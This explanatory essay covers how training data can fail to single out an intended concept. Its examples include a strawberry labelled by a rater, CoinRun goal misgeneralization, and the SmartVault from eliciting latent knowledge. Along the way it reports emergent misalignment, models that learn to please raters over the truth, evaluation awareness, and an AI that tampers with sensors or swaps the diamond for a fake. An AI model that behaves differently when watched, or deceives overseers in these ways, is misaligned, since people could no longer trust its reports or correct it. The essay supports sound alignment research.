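# Can vast and diverse training data single out the intended concept?

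## What does it mean for several concepts to fit the same training data?

A neural network is a program that learns from examples instead of following written rules. Data passes through layers of simple units, and each connection between units has a strength, called its weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that the training algorithm adjusts these weights when the network makes mistakes, so that its outputs improve. Developers choose the examples but have much less control over what the network learns from them, because a set of examples is often consistent with more than one concept.

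To detect a mistake, the algorithm needs a label to compare an output with. A label is the answer, score or rating that comes with a training example, and that the network learns to reproduce or to earn. It might be the word "strawberry" for a photograph, or a rater's thumbs-up for a chatbot's reply. The feedback process is everything that produces the labels, including what the raters see, believe and write down, or the automatic test used in their place. Raters' beliefs are part of this process because they affect the ratings. Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, showed that feedback can reflect people's misconceptions about how an environment works, which standard methods may then mistake for preferences.

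### Loss, and why it can tie

The loss is a number for how far a network's outputs fall from the labels, and training consists of lowering it. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, write the expected loss, which they call risk, as

R(f) = E[ ℓ( f(X), Y ) ]

Here f is the rule that turns an input X into an output, Y is the label, and ℓ is the penalty for a single case. The E stands for the average over the training distribution, meaning the range of cases from which the examples come, with their frequencies. In practice the algorithm works with the average over the n examples it has:

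L(f) = (1/n) · [ ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ) ]

With the simplest penalty, 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the average penalty is the share of examples the network gets wrong.

Only outputs and labels appear in that sum. So if two rules, f and g, give the same output on every training example, their losses are equal, whatever the labels are and however much the rules differ on other inputs. If f and g disagree on one training example in a thousand, their losses under the simple penalty differ by at most 0.001.

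Developers normally check a trained network on examples they held back, but those come from the same distribution as the training data, so the check can't separate concepts that fit that data equally well. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many predictors with about the same near-optimal risk. They tested for this in production-grade systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language and patient records, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which sets the network's starting point. In every application they found predictors that scored equally well on held-back data but behaved differently on tests built to probe a particular behaviour. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) attributes this to the loss itself, which is estimated from data inside the training domain and so, by definition, doesn't determine performance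 outside it.

### The strawberry on the pedestal

In *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* (2016), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined developers who want an AI to put a strawberry on the pedestal in front of its webcam. They first try to teach it the concept "strawberry" by example. User1 places objects in front of the camera, some of them strawberries. User2 watches and presses a button to give a positive label when they see what looks like a strawberry on the pedestal. After training, the AI can produce its own objects to put in the room.

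Each label comes at the end of a long causal chain. A farm grows the strawberry, User1 carries it to the pedestal, User2 sees it and judges it to be a strawberry, and User2 presses the button. The training data records the button press, although the developers mean the label to refer to the fruit.

The intended concept is the one the developers want the network to use. In this case, it covers edible strawberries and leaves out plastic ones. Arbital's *Goal-concept identification*, a companion page on the online encyclopedia where Yudkowsky published these problems, supposes that people understand "strawberry" well enough as long as nobody deliberately tries to fool them.

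Other concepts fit the examples too. A candidate concept is one that the network represents, or could represent, and that predicts the labels well enough to survive training. Yudkowsky lists several rivals: things that come from strawberry farms, things that make User2 think "strawberry", and any chain of events that ends with the button going down. In *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data*, Yudkowsky (2016) adds a cruder rival, the pattern of pixels itself, since the AI receives only pixels and never the fruit. An AI that took this pattern as its goal might hold a picture up to its own webcam.

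The first two rows below are ordinary training cases. The other three are cases that User1 might never have thought to include.

| What happens in the room | It is a strawberry | It comes from a strawberry farm | It looks like a strawberry to User2 | It presses the button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supermarket strawberry on the pedestal | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Scarf on the pedestal | no | no | no | no |
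| Strawberry from somebody's garden | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Convincing plastic strawberry | no | no | yes | yes |
| Small robot that runs to the button and pushes it | no | no | no | yes |

If the training set contains ten thousand supermarket strawberries and ten thousand scarves, the four columns agree on every example, so the four candidates have exactly the same loss. Only a different kind of example could break the tie, so adding another million supermarket strawberries would not help.

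### Where a network gets its candidates

The candidates so far are hypothetical rules, but a real network can only use a concept it can represent. Large language models acquire most of their concepts before anyone rates their outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, a model processes billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or audio and gradually forms abstract features that help it interpret new inputs. Post-training then refines the model, either on chosen examples or by reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others, often according to human raters' preferences.

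Training a system to predict doesn't obviously give it tidy concepts. *Alignment By Default* points out that a simulation of every molecule in a forest would predict the forest very well without containing an easily identifiable representation of "tree". Yet trained networks often do have something simple that responds to trees, perhaps one neuron or one direction in the activity of a few. The essay explains this by arguing that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary of only the information about a tree that matters to things far away from it. On this basis, it gives a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction, including neural networks, will end up with a similarly simple representation of human values, though this figure is a judgement and not based on measurement.

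*Generalization Analogies* (2023) notes that fine-tuning data is a tiny share of a language model's training data, and cites several lines of evidence that fine-tuning teaches these models no new concepts or knowledge. If so, the fine-tuning labels mostly affect which existing concepts drive the output, and they can fail to select the intended one. The paper interprets earlier failures as a sign that models trained to follow instructions do not distinguish "follow the instructions" from "imitate an agreeable human" when the data fits both.

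Work on image classifiers had already distinguished between having a feature and relying on it. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) studied networks that relied heavily on misleading cues, such as the background of a picture. These networks had still learned the features of the object itself, in some cases even when every training image paired the object with its usual cue. Retraining only the last layer, which turns features into an answer, reduced the reliance on the cue. *Complexity Matters* (2024) found, however, that networks keep the unwanted feature even after they have learned the intended one well.

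The most direct evidence for language models comes from emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad answers makes a model malicious on unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on wrong answers from one field at a time. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, the model answered a request for quick money by suggesting a bank robbery. The team then trained a sparse autoencoder on part of GPT-4o's pre-training data to split the model's internal activity into 2.1 million separate features. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning, tested each by strengthening it, and kept the ten with the most control over the malicious behaviour. Strengthening one of these, which they call a "toxic persona", made the original model misbehave,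 and weakening it suppressed the misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models. Training on bad car advice had apparently strengthened a concept of a bad character that the model already had.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, ran a stricter test on one model with 14 billion weights. Before any harmful fine-tuning, Nadaf had the model read identical text twice, once under an instruction that described the speaker as reckless and once under one that described the speaker as careful, and took the difference in its internal activity as the "persona" component. Blocking this component throughout fine-tuning cut broadly misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, while blocking a random component of the same size changed nothing. But blocking the persona component also abolished the narrow behaviour that the fine-tuning was meant to teach. The model had also already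 been through instruction training, so the test does not show whether the component came from pre-training.

Fine-tuning seems to change only part of what a network represents. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found that between 7% and 27% of features shifted, and that a small fraction of them accounted for most of the change. But whether fine-tuning works by strengthening a concept that is already present may depend on the method. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), fine-tuning on insecure code moved models towards an existing persona direction when it used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. Full fine-tuning on the same kind of data moved them away from that direction.

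For training on ratings there is a formula that shows how unintended concepts get in. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, start from a standard result. Let π₀(y|x) be the probability that the model gives reply y to prompt x before this stage, r(x,y) the reward for that reply, and β a setting for how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. The best possible model after training is then

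π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x,y) / β )

A reward usually bundles several qualities together. If c₁, c₂ and so on score a reply on separate concepts, and if those concepts are statistically independent (a strong assumption), the formula splits into a sum:

log π*(y|x) = log π₀(y|x) + (1/β) · [ log c₁(x,y) + log c₂(x,y) + … ] + K(x)

where K(x) depends only on the prompt. Every concept that goes along with high ratings gets a term. "Flatters the user" enters the sum in the same way as "answers correctly", and no part of the formula marks which of them the developers had in mind. When Bhalla and colleagues examined a model trained on Dolci, a widely used open set of preference data, they found that it resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards) less well than it had before that stage.

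A network can have the intended concept and still act on another. For example, an AI might represent "strawberry" perfectly well but pursue button presses instead. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that early familiarity with ideas like honesty makes those ideas more likely to shape a model's motives, but grants that a system can know what honesty means without being motivated by it.

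### Accidental and systematic correlation

The rivals to "strawberry" fit the data for different reasons. One is accidental correlation, where two concepts agree only because of which examples somebody collected, and other examples would break the agreement. "Strawberry" and "comes from a strawberry farm" agree in the data because User1 shops at a supermarket. A strawberry from a garden would raise the farm candidate's loss, because User2 would press the button and the candidate predicts no press. A handful of straw from the farm would also raise its loss, because the candidate predicts a press and User2 would not press.

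Two concepts are systematically correlated when the feedback process or the structure of the world makes them agree in every new batch of data. Strawberries look like strawberries to User2 because of their colour and shape, so "strawberry" and "looks like a strawberry to User2" will also agree on the next thousand strawberries, wherever User1 gets them. The two concepts differ on a good plastic copy, but the copy fools User2 into pressing the button, so the label matches "looks like a strawberry to User2" and contradicts "strawberry".

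D'Amour and colleagues make a similar distinction, and their example of a systematic problem is medical. Doctors had drawn surgical ink around skin lesions that they judged cancerous, and a network for diagnosing lesions came to rely strongly on the ink. Since the doctors may have known things that the photograph doesn't show, a predictor with the lowest possible loss has to use the marks. More photographs collected in the same way would also contain ink. D'Amour and colleagues contrast this with problems where the picture contains all the information needed, and the training set merely lacks the cases that would separate a shortcut from the intended concept. The ink example also shows that "systematic" is relative to a feedback process, since photographs taken before the doctor marks the lesions would not contain ink.

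Hardly anyone doubts that varied data can remove the farm candidate, but people disagree about whether it can remove the User2 candidate. In the 2023 dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, whose example is human happiness, one participant suggests that enough examples (a trillion, say) might pin a concept down in every respect that people care about, even if it never matches theirs exactly. The other expects a network that trains hard on human ratings to end up pursuing the process that produces the ratings, because that is what the training rewards. In the pedestal example, the optimistic view is that gardens, odd lighting, half-eaten fruit and many other cases would leave the network with something close enough to "strawberry". The pessimistic view is that User2 labels every one of those cases, so none of them can be evidence against "looks like a strawberry to User2".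 On Yudkowsky's account, that candidate even fits the labels better than "strawberry" does.

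## How many wrong candidates does diverse data rule out?

In that dialogue, Eli Tyre makes the case for rich data and the alignment researcher John Wentworth answers him. Tyre admits that his own concept of happiness is imprecise and breaks down under a little analysis, so there is no exact target for an AI to miss, and several different concepts might match it well enough. In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, he imagines giving a powerful AI a trillion examples of situations he would call happy, such as picnics, films with friends and hard work on a project, along with many edge cases he couldn't think up himself. The set also contains near misses, like a camping trip that the camper hates.

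The examples don't have to settle every question about the concept. Tyre would not object if an AI concluded that happy people are better off as emulations (minds that run on computers), because he doesn't think the value of a life depends on what the mind runs on. But he would be horrified if the AI filled the world with figures that went through the motions of having fun while nobody experienced anything. The examples therefore have to show that consciousness is required, but can leave open what the mind runs on. He compares this to putting bounds around a volume rather than hitting a point.

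The consciousness example also shows how much depends on which cases are in the trillion. A trillion recordings of real picnics would contain no case that separates "these people are having fun" from "these figures behave exactly as if they were having fun", because nobody has ever recorded a picnic of perfect but unconscious imitations of people. Written descriptions could include such a case, as Tyre's does, but only if somebody thinks of it.

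Wentworth accepts part of the argument. He thinks an AI would form something like the human concept of happiness without any labels, and that an AI which really pursued that concept might turn out all right, even if it optimised hard. But he doubts that training on ratings would produce such an AI.

He also objects to the step from "my concept is vague" to "any of several concepts will do". If Alice wants a "flurgle" but can't tell whether that means a chair, a petunia or a volcano, Bob won't necessarily satisfy her with a petunia. Tyre replies that one undefined word carries very little information, whereas training would be more like a million rounds of twenty questions. The reply is fair as far as the quantity of information goes, since twenty yes-or-no answers can separate about a million possibilities and each further answer can double that number.

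### Counting the examples

Learning theory, the mathematical study of learning from examples, has an exact counterpart to this guessing game. Let H be a finite set of |H| candidates. The developers draw m independent random examples from the training distribution, and the learner discards every candidate that mislabels any of them.

Call a candidate bad if it disagrees with the labels on more than a fraction ε of the training distribution. A bad candidate gets one random example right with a probability below 1 − ε. It gets all m examples right with a probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is no larger than e^(−εm). Since there are at most |H| bad candidates, the chance that even one of them survives is at most

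|H| · e^(−εm)

Let δ be the largest such chance that the developers will accept. Requiring the expression to be no larger than δ, and solving for m, gives

m ≥ (1/ε) · ( ln|H| + ln(1/δ) )

where ln is the natural logarithm.

Suppose there are 2^1000 candidates, the developers tolerate disagreement on one case in a thousand (ε = 0.001), and they accept a 1% risk of failure (δ = 0.01). Then ln|H| is about 693.1 and ln(1/δ) is about 4.6. Dividing their sum, about 697.8, by ε gives about 698,000 examples.

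That is a small number of examples for 2^1000 candidates, which outnumber the atoms in the observable universe and are enough to include every rule that someone could write in 125 characters of plain text, at eight bits per character. The number is small because it grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so doubling the candidates adds only about 693 examples. With Tyre's trillion examples, the developers could limit the error to about 7 cases in ten billion for the same set of candidates. A trillion examples would be far more than enough if the number of wrong concepts were the only problem.

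The figure depends on treating candidates as short rules. A network with a billion 16-bit weights has 2^16,000,000,000 possible settings, and if every setting counts as a separate candidate, the formula gives about 11 trillion examples. That number is sufficient but not necessary, and networks often learn from far fewer examples. When they do, the guarantee has to come from something about how the network learns rather than from counting candidates.

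Ordinary training also differs from the idealised learner in that it lowers an average penalty instead of throwing out candidates that make errors. One error in 698,000 examples raises that average by only 0.0000014, so a candidate that the idealised learner would discard at once might survive for a long time in a real network.

### Which candidates survive

Even the idealised learner keeps every candidate that agrees with the labels on the cases it happened to see. Take the farm candidate from the pedestal example, and suppose that strawberries from gardens are the only cases on which it goes wrong. Whether 698,000 examples remove it depends on how common those strawberries are in the training distribution:

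| Garden strawberries in the training distribution | Chance that 698,000 examples contain none |
|---|---|
| 1 case in 10,000 | practically zero |
| 1 case in 100,000 | about 0.1% |
| 1 case in a million | about 50% |
| 1 case in 10 million | about 93% |
| never | 100% |

The formula allows for this, because a candidate that errs on one case in a million isn't bad by its definition. That is reasonable for many purposes, but it becomes a problem when the rare cases matter most, or when the system is later used where they are much more common. If an AI bought all its fruit from gardens, the farm candidate would be wrong nearly every time, and you couldn't tell this from the value of ε measured on supermarket fruit.

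The formula also measures error against the labels rather than the intended concept, so it can't rule out a candidate that predicts User2's button presses perfectly.

Looking inside the network doesn't make up for missing cases either. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from translation into Spanish, where a translator has to pick a grammatical gender for "the doctor". In the imagined training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. Researchers find a neuron that switches on whenever the network chooses the masculine form. The neuron could be responding to "doctor", which would be a bias, or to "male", which would be harmless when the sentence says that the doctor is a man. It would behave the same way on this data in either case. To find out which it responds to, the researchers would have to try sentences about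 female doctors or about men who aren't doctors, which the training data lacked.

### Volume and variety

Large training sets are often varied too, so it is easy to confuse the number of examples with their variety. In *Broadening the training set for alignment*, Seth Herd (2026) separates the two with an example from a laboratory where he worked on neural networks as models of the brain. The laboratory trained a network to recognise everyday objects, including forks. Herd compares the training data to an island, with tests at different distances from it.

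A new fork of a familiar design, seen from a familiar angle, is close to the training data. If the training forks have three or five tines, a fork with four falls between them, though no training example matches it. A fork with six tines is outside the training range in that one respect but resembles the training forks in most others. A two-tined wooden fork, seen from below through a glass table against the light, is far from the training data in several respects at once. More photographs of three-tined steel forks would only repeat cases the data already covers.

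Herd distinguishes two ways to enlarge the island. Developers can add new kinds of cases that need a decision, such as the six-tined fork, and say how they want the network to classify them. They can also vary details that shouldn't matter, such as lighting or surface patterns. Tyre gives an example of why the second kind is necessary. An AI might learn that stabbing people with pine-handled knives is bad, but treat using a birch-handled knife as a way round the rule.

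In one simplified setting, it is known exactly how much variety is enough. An environment is a batch of examples collected under the same conditions, such as all the pictures taken in one kitchen with one camera. Invariant risk minimization is a training method that looks for features whose relation to the label is the same in every environment, on the theory that misleading features will shift from one to the next. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021) worked out how many environments the method needs in this setting.

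In a simplified version of their model, the label y is +1 or −1, and there are d misleading features, which form a list of numbers z. In environment e, these numbers scatter around y·μₑ with variance σₑ². The list μₑ records how strongly each misleading feature goes along with the label in that environment. The method can also combine the features, giving each a weight in a list p and adding them up. The combination passes for trustworthy if it gives equally strong evidence about the label everywhere, which requires

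p·μₑ / σₑ² = c

with the same number c in every environment. Each environment adds one equation, and p contains d unknown weights. With d environments or fewer, there is generally a solution, meaning a mixture of misleading features that looks perfectly stable. With more than d environments, the equations generally have no solution except p = 0, which ignores the misleading features altogether.

Suppose there are two misleading features, the brightness of the light and the redness of the cloth under the strawberry. In the first kitchen, when there is a strawberry on the pedestal, the light tends to be 1 unit brighter than average and the cloth 2 units redder. In the second kitchen, the light tends to be 2 units brighter and the cloth 1 unit redder. (Without a strawberry, both shift by the same amounts in the opposite direction, and the scatter around these averages is the same in every kitchen.)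 Neither feature is stable by itself, but brightness plus redness comes to 3 in both kitchens, so the sum looks like a reliable sign of strawberries. In a third kitchen, where each feature shifts by 1 unit, the sum is 2, so it isn't stable either. No other weighting of the two features is stable across all three kitchens.

These equations assume unlimited data from each environment, so they don't include the number of examples. A trillion pictures from one kitchen still count as one environment. With a thousand misleading features, the method would need 1,001 environments, and they would have to differ in the right ways, since two identical kitchens give the same equation twice.

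This result covers one training method and a linear model, so it doesn't set a minimum for networks in general. Rosenfeld and colleagues also show that, with non-linear models, the method can fail badly on test data that differ enough from the training environments. And nobody can count the misleading features in a real photograph or conversation. Still, the more ways the data can mislead a network, the more varied they have to be.

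### Moving the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave an early demonstration by training agents on CoinRun, a video game with essentially one misleading feature. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points and is the only reward. A program generates the levels, so they vary a great deal, but in training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. "Get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" therefore matched on every training level.

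When the team moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still dodging enemies well. CoinRun belongs to Procgen, a set of games designed to teach skills that carry over to new levels, and the agent's skills did carry over. The variety in walls and enemies had made the agent a competent runner but had done nothing to separate the goal of getting the coin from the goal of reaching the end of the level.

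The team then trained a series of agents, varying the share of training levels in which the coin was placed at random. Moving it in just 2% of levels greatly reduced how often the agent missed the coin in the test, and larger shares reduced this further. They do not describe a share above which the agent reliably seeks the coin.

The 2% is striking because so little reward was at stake. An agent that always ran to the right-hand end and never touched a moved coin would have lost at most 0.2 points per level on average, out of a possible 10. Real training can evidently respond to a small difference in reward if it consistently favors the same behavior. Training may also have strengthened an existing tendency to pick up coins, since even when every training coin lay at the end, the agent picked up moved coins more often than an agent that couldn't see them would have by accident.

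A maze game from the same paper was harder to correct. In training, a mouse looked for cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and in the test it went to that corner wherever the cheese was. The cheese was then allowed to appear anywhere within a region around the corner, and the region was made larger in steps. The mouse got better at finding cheese elsewhere as the region grew, but it kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large, long after the corner had stopped being a perfect predictor. A few coins placed anywhere seem to have helped more than many pieces of cheese placed near the usual spot, though the games differ too much for a direct comparison.

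Accidental correlations can also come from the proportions of objects in the training data. In another of the team's games, the agent collects keys, uses them to open chests, and earns points only for the chests. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth collecting. The test mazes had the same kinds of objects, but twice as many keys as chests. There the agent routinely gathered all the keys before it opened the remaining chests, although this gained it nothing.

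Even in these small worlds, the first test didn't show what an agent had learned. "Go right" and "go to the tall wall at the end" both explained the behaviour in CoinRun, and the team needed further experiments to show that "go right" was the better explanation. The team also found that the part of the network that chooses moves had learned a different stand-in for the coin from the part that predicts reward. In a maze where the reward had always been a yellow line, an agent given a yellow gem and a red line chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Nothing in its training had favoured colour over shape, so the bias towards colour came from the network itself.

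### Pictures from the whole web

Nobody can arrange the contents of the web the way a game designer can move a coin, but this may not be necessary. The web-scale collections of images and text that models learn from presumably include pictures of umbrellas in the sun and of people standing dry beside lakes, and those pictures could break the usual correlations.

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, tested whether misleading cues cause errors in leading models. They gave GPT-4o 55,911 multiple-choice questions about pictures from existing tests, and it got 11,225 wrong. GPT-4o then identified 1,717 of these errors as probably caused by a misleading cue, and human annotators accepted 194 of them. For each of the 194, the team generated ten artificial pictures with the suspected cue and ten without it, all with the same correct answer. For example, the correct answer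 might be "sunny" whether or not the picture showed a person holding an umbrella. The team kept a question only if the cue lowered the accuracy of at least one of three leading models by at least 30 percentage points.

That left 124 distinct misleading cues, each with one real photograph and ten artificial pictures. In some, the background misled the model, which might judge a person to be wet because they were near a lake. In others, one object suggested another, so the model mistook a walker with ski poles for a skier. In the largest group, at 37%, one figure was so prominent that the model overlooked the one in the question.

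Yang and colleagues tested 15 models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which have both had several successors since. On the real photographs, no model scored above 37.9%, which is less than the 40.7% expected from random guessing. On ordinary questions from the same sources, the models scored between 64% and 85%. Every model whose results the team broke down by category was right less than half the time in the background cues category.

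The team picked these photographs because they fooled GPT-4o, and models with similar training may fail on similar pictures, so the below-chance scores are less alarming than they look. The artificial pictures give a somewhat fairer comparison. On those, the best model scored 51%, still far below its 82% on ordinary questions. The 124 confirmed cues amount to about 1% of GPT-4o's errors, though strict filtering may have removed many genuine cases. So web-scale data had not eliminated the misleading cues, but the study doesn't show how often they affect ordinary use.

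Telling GPT-4o to look out for misleading features and describe them before answering raised its accuracy on the real photographs from 16% to 42%. The model could evidently make better use of the rest of the picture than it normally did.

In the more important experiment, the team fine-tuned two open models, Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on different kinds of data. They divided the 124 cues so that no cue in the test set had appeared in fine-tuning. The first two columns of results below are for real photographs with unseen misleading cues.

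| Fine-tuning data | Unseen cues, Llama | Unseen cues, Qwen | Ordinary questions, Llama | Ordinary questions, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6% | 35.2% | 73.4% | 81.2% |
| Ordinary questions | 48.8% | 34.4% | 71.2% | 79.8% |
| Real photographs with misleading cues | 59.2% | 45.6% | 66.5% | 81.4% |
| Artificial pictures with misleading cues | 80.0% | 78.4% | 56.8% | 67.2% |
| Artificial pictures and ordinary questions | 71.2% | 64.8% | 64.7% | 74.5% |

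The rows for ordinary questions and for artificial pictures come close to a direct test of variety against volume, because each set held 1,240 questions before the team split it for training and testing. Training on the ordinary questions left Qwen's score unchanged, while training on the artificial pictures, which contain misleading cues, more than doubled its score on cues absent from its training. Even the real photographs, which numbered about a hundred, helped both models more than the much larger set of ordinary questions.

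This result goes beyond the elimination argument, in which a training case rules out a wrong candidate by contradicting it. No training case contradicted the particular cues in the test. The models seem to have learned something more general, which Yang and colleagues describe as a skill of not being distracted by a dominant correlation. If that holds up, developers don't have to anticipate every misleading feature, and Tyre's hope is more realistic than a count of environments would suggest. However, the test set had only about 25 cues.

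Despite this gain, Qwen's score on ordinary questions fell by 14 percentage points and Llama's by nearly 17. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that the models normally rely on shortcuts for part of their performance, which is plausible, since shortcuts such as inferring rain from umbrellas usually work. But the results also fit another explanation, that the models learned to distrust the obvious answer. That answer was wrong in nearly all the artificial pictures, so "distrust the obvious answer" would have predicted the labels well, as would "look at the whole scene". A model that distrusted the obvious answer would improve on misleading pictures and get worse on ordinary ones, as both models did. Adding ordinary questions to the training mix, which should count against that rule, recovered about half of the loss.

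If this is right, the corrective data introduced a new accidental correlation. The remedy would again be more varied data, this time with misleading and reliable cues mixed in realistic proportions.

Text models showed a similar problem earlier. In natural language inference, a model judges whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Lee and colleagues recount that models could often answer correctly on popular data sets after seeing only one of the two sentences, which means they were relying on patterns in the wording. Researchers responded with harder examples, filtered data and altered training methods, and several of these remedies worked. But they first had to discover the shortcut, and Lee and colleagues note that people often find such flaws by chance or intuition. Researchers can usually break an accidental correlation once they know about it, but the ones nobody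 has noticed stay in the data.

### Decisions that a model has not faced

A company may train a model mostly on conversations and small tasks, then rely on the habits it learned there when the model has far more power. Herd compares this to training on steel forks and testing on the wooden one seen through a glass table. He proposes putting the important decisions into the training set, to do for a model's goals what the moved coins did for CoinRun. In one scenario, a user argues convincingly that the model should copy itself out of its developer's control to prevent a disaster. In another, the model realises that it could influence people until they ran the world in a way that nearly everyone would prefer.

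A program would generate many versions of each scenario, with different settings, details and lengths. Herd expects that a small share of such examples might be enough to help, which would keep the cost low. The CoinRun result gives some support to this expectation. Herd doesn't claim that this approach would solve alignment by itself.

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that ordinary alignment data leave a lot undecided. The team first trained models on artificial documents about a "Model Spec", a text in which a developer sets out how its models should behave, and then gave them identical alignment fine-tuning. Models with different specs could end up with different values, so the fine-tuning examples must have been compatible with more than one set of values. The documents determined which values a model learned, although they contained no labels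 for the fine-tuning cases. The method also substantially reduced harmful choices by models working as agents.

However, broadening the data without regard to content could strengthen the wrong candidate. According to OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, Tice and colleagues (2026) found that training on artificial documents about misaligned AI made models behave worse.

Anthropic may already have tried Herd's proposal. A reader commented under Herd's essay that Anthropic seemed to have trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 in much this way, and that the model had become more aware of when it was being evaluated. Herd agreed and called it bad news. A comment exchange is weak evidence, but there is a likely mechanism. If every high-stakes decision in the training set looks like an invented scenario, "never escape" and "never escape when this looks like a test" require the same behavior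 in all of them. Generating another million scenarios in the same style would not rule out either candidate.

That correlation is still accidental, because scenarios that a model couldn't tell from real use would break it. Such scenarios would be hard to write, and developers would also need to keep equally realistic ones out of training to check whether the training had worked. The same reader considers this the hardest part of the proposal.

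Herd also worries about training a model to reach predetermined conclusions about its own goals. Suppose most of its training rewards the ruthless pursuit of power, and a final stage teaches it to conclude that it is a helpful assistant. He expects a strong reasoner to notice the conflict and decide that it was wrong about itself. The examples from the final stage would be a small part of the model's evidence about its goals, and the rest would point the other way.

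Tyre's claim therefore has good support for accidental correlations, provided that the data includes the separating cases and they differ enough from the usual ones. The number of candidates is hardly an obstacle, and training on some misleading cues can even help with others. But in both CoinRun and SpuriVerse, the separating cases were labeled correctly. The game gave 10 points for the coin wherever it was, and the correct answer for a sunny street was "sunny" whatever the people in it were carrying. If the game had rewarded reaching the wall instead, moving the coin would have taught the agent to ignore it.

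## Why can labels fail to separate some concepts however many are collected?

CoinRun paid 10 points for the coin wherever it lay, so nobody's opinion came between the coin and the reward. With human raters, somebody's opinion always does. Whether an object really is a strawberry can affect User2's button only by affecting what User2 sees, and through that what User2 believes:

truth → evidence → belief → label

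Each arrow stands for an influence. The reply to Tyre's trillion examples depends on this chain having no arrow directly from the truth to the label.

### What the truth adds once you know the belief

Write T for the truth about a case, B for the rater's belief and L for the label. The missing arrow means that

P(L | B, T) = P(L | B)

If you know that User2 believes the object is a strawberry, learning that it is plastic doesn't change your prediction about the button. In statistical terms, the label is conditionally independent of the truth given User2's belief.

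The consequence for training takes two steps. Let H(L|V) be the uncertainty about the label that remains once you know some fact V. Under log loss, a standard penalty for predictions in the form of probabilities, this is also the lowest average loss that any predictor working from V can reach. Extra information never raises the average uncertainty, so H(L|B,T) ≤ H(L|T). The missing arrow gives H(L|B,T) = H(L|B). Putting these together,

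H(L | B) ≤ H(L | T)

A predictor that works from the rater's belief can therefore do at least as well as one that works from the truth. The inequality doesn't depend on the number or variety of examples. Examples with gardens, odd lighting or half-eaten fruit change how often each kind of case comes up, but they don't change the chain.

As with the plastic strawberry, the label matches the belief wherever belief and truth differ. User2 might occasionally hit the button by accident and produce a label that matches the truth. But these accidents don't depend on the truth, so they can't make the truth a better predictor of the label than the belief overall.

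An intended concept and a rival form an inseparable pair when, apart from labelling mistakes, no label from the given feedback process ever favours the intended concept over the rival. Changing the feedback process can therefore make a pair separable. If User2 bit into every object before pressing the button, plastic strawberries would stop earning positive labels, and "looks like a strawberry to User2" would no longer fit the labels. But "seems like a strawberry to User2 after a bite" would still fit them. Learning this new rival would be much less of a problem, since few things other than strawberries pass the bite test, but the labels still couldn't favour the intended concept over it.

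The network has to infer what the rater saw and what the rater would conclude from it, because the rater's belief isn't one of its inputs. A network that can't predict a rater's mistakes will give the same answers whichever of the two concepts it uses, so the argument applies most strongly to capable networks.

It also applies when the network has information that the rater lacks. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out in *When Your AIs Deceive You* that ChatGPT's users rate its answers without seeing the online content it drew on. Suppose a model has read a timetable that gives a train at 9:40, and the conversation shows that the user expects 9:15. The model may represent both times internally. If the user gives a thumbs-up to answers that confirm the expected time, training rewards "9:15", and the model gets no reward for knowing the right time. When the user happens to be right, training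 rewards the true time, but only because the user also expects it.

### The SmartVault

The best-known version of the problem comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), published by the Alignment Research Center. It describes an imaginary building, the SmartVault, that protects a diamond. The SmartVault has too many sensors and moving parts for a person to operate well, so its owners train an AI to do it.

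The core of this AI is a model that predicts what the camera will show, given the footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions for the vault. People watch the predicted videos and judge how good they look. A second model learns to imitate these judgements, and the AI searches for actions whose predicted videos score well.

Many of the action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One might replace the diamond with a fake. Another might let a thief take it while something in front of the camera displays a picture of the diamond on its pedestal. People would judge both videos good. Yet the predictor's computations must represent the tampering somewhere, or it would have predicted an empty pedestal. Christiano and colleagues use "latent knowledge" for information that the predictor has but the video doesn't show.

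The owners add a second output to the predictor so that they can ask it questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" This output, called the reporter, shares the predictor's internal computation. To train it, they need cases with trustworthy answers, so they let a weak AI run the vault. Its plans are simple enough that people can follow them and see when it tampers with a sensor, so all the labels in this training set are correct. They hope the reporter will also give honest answers about plans that nobody can follow.

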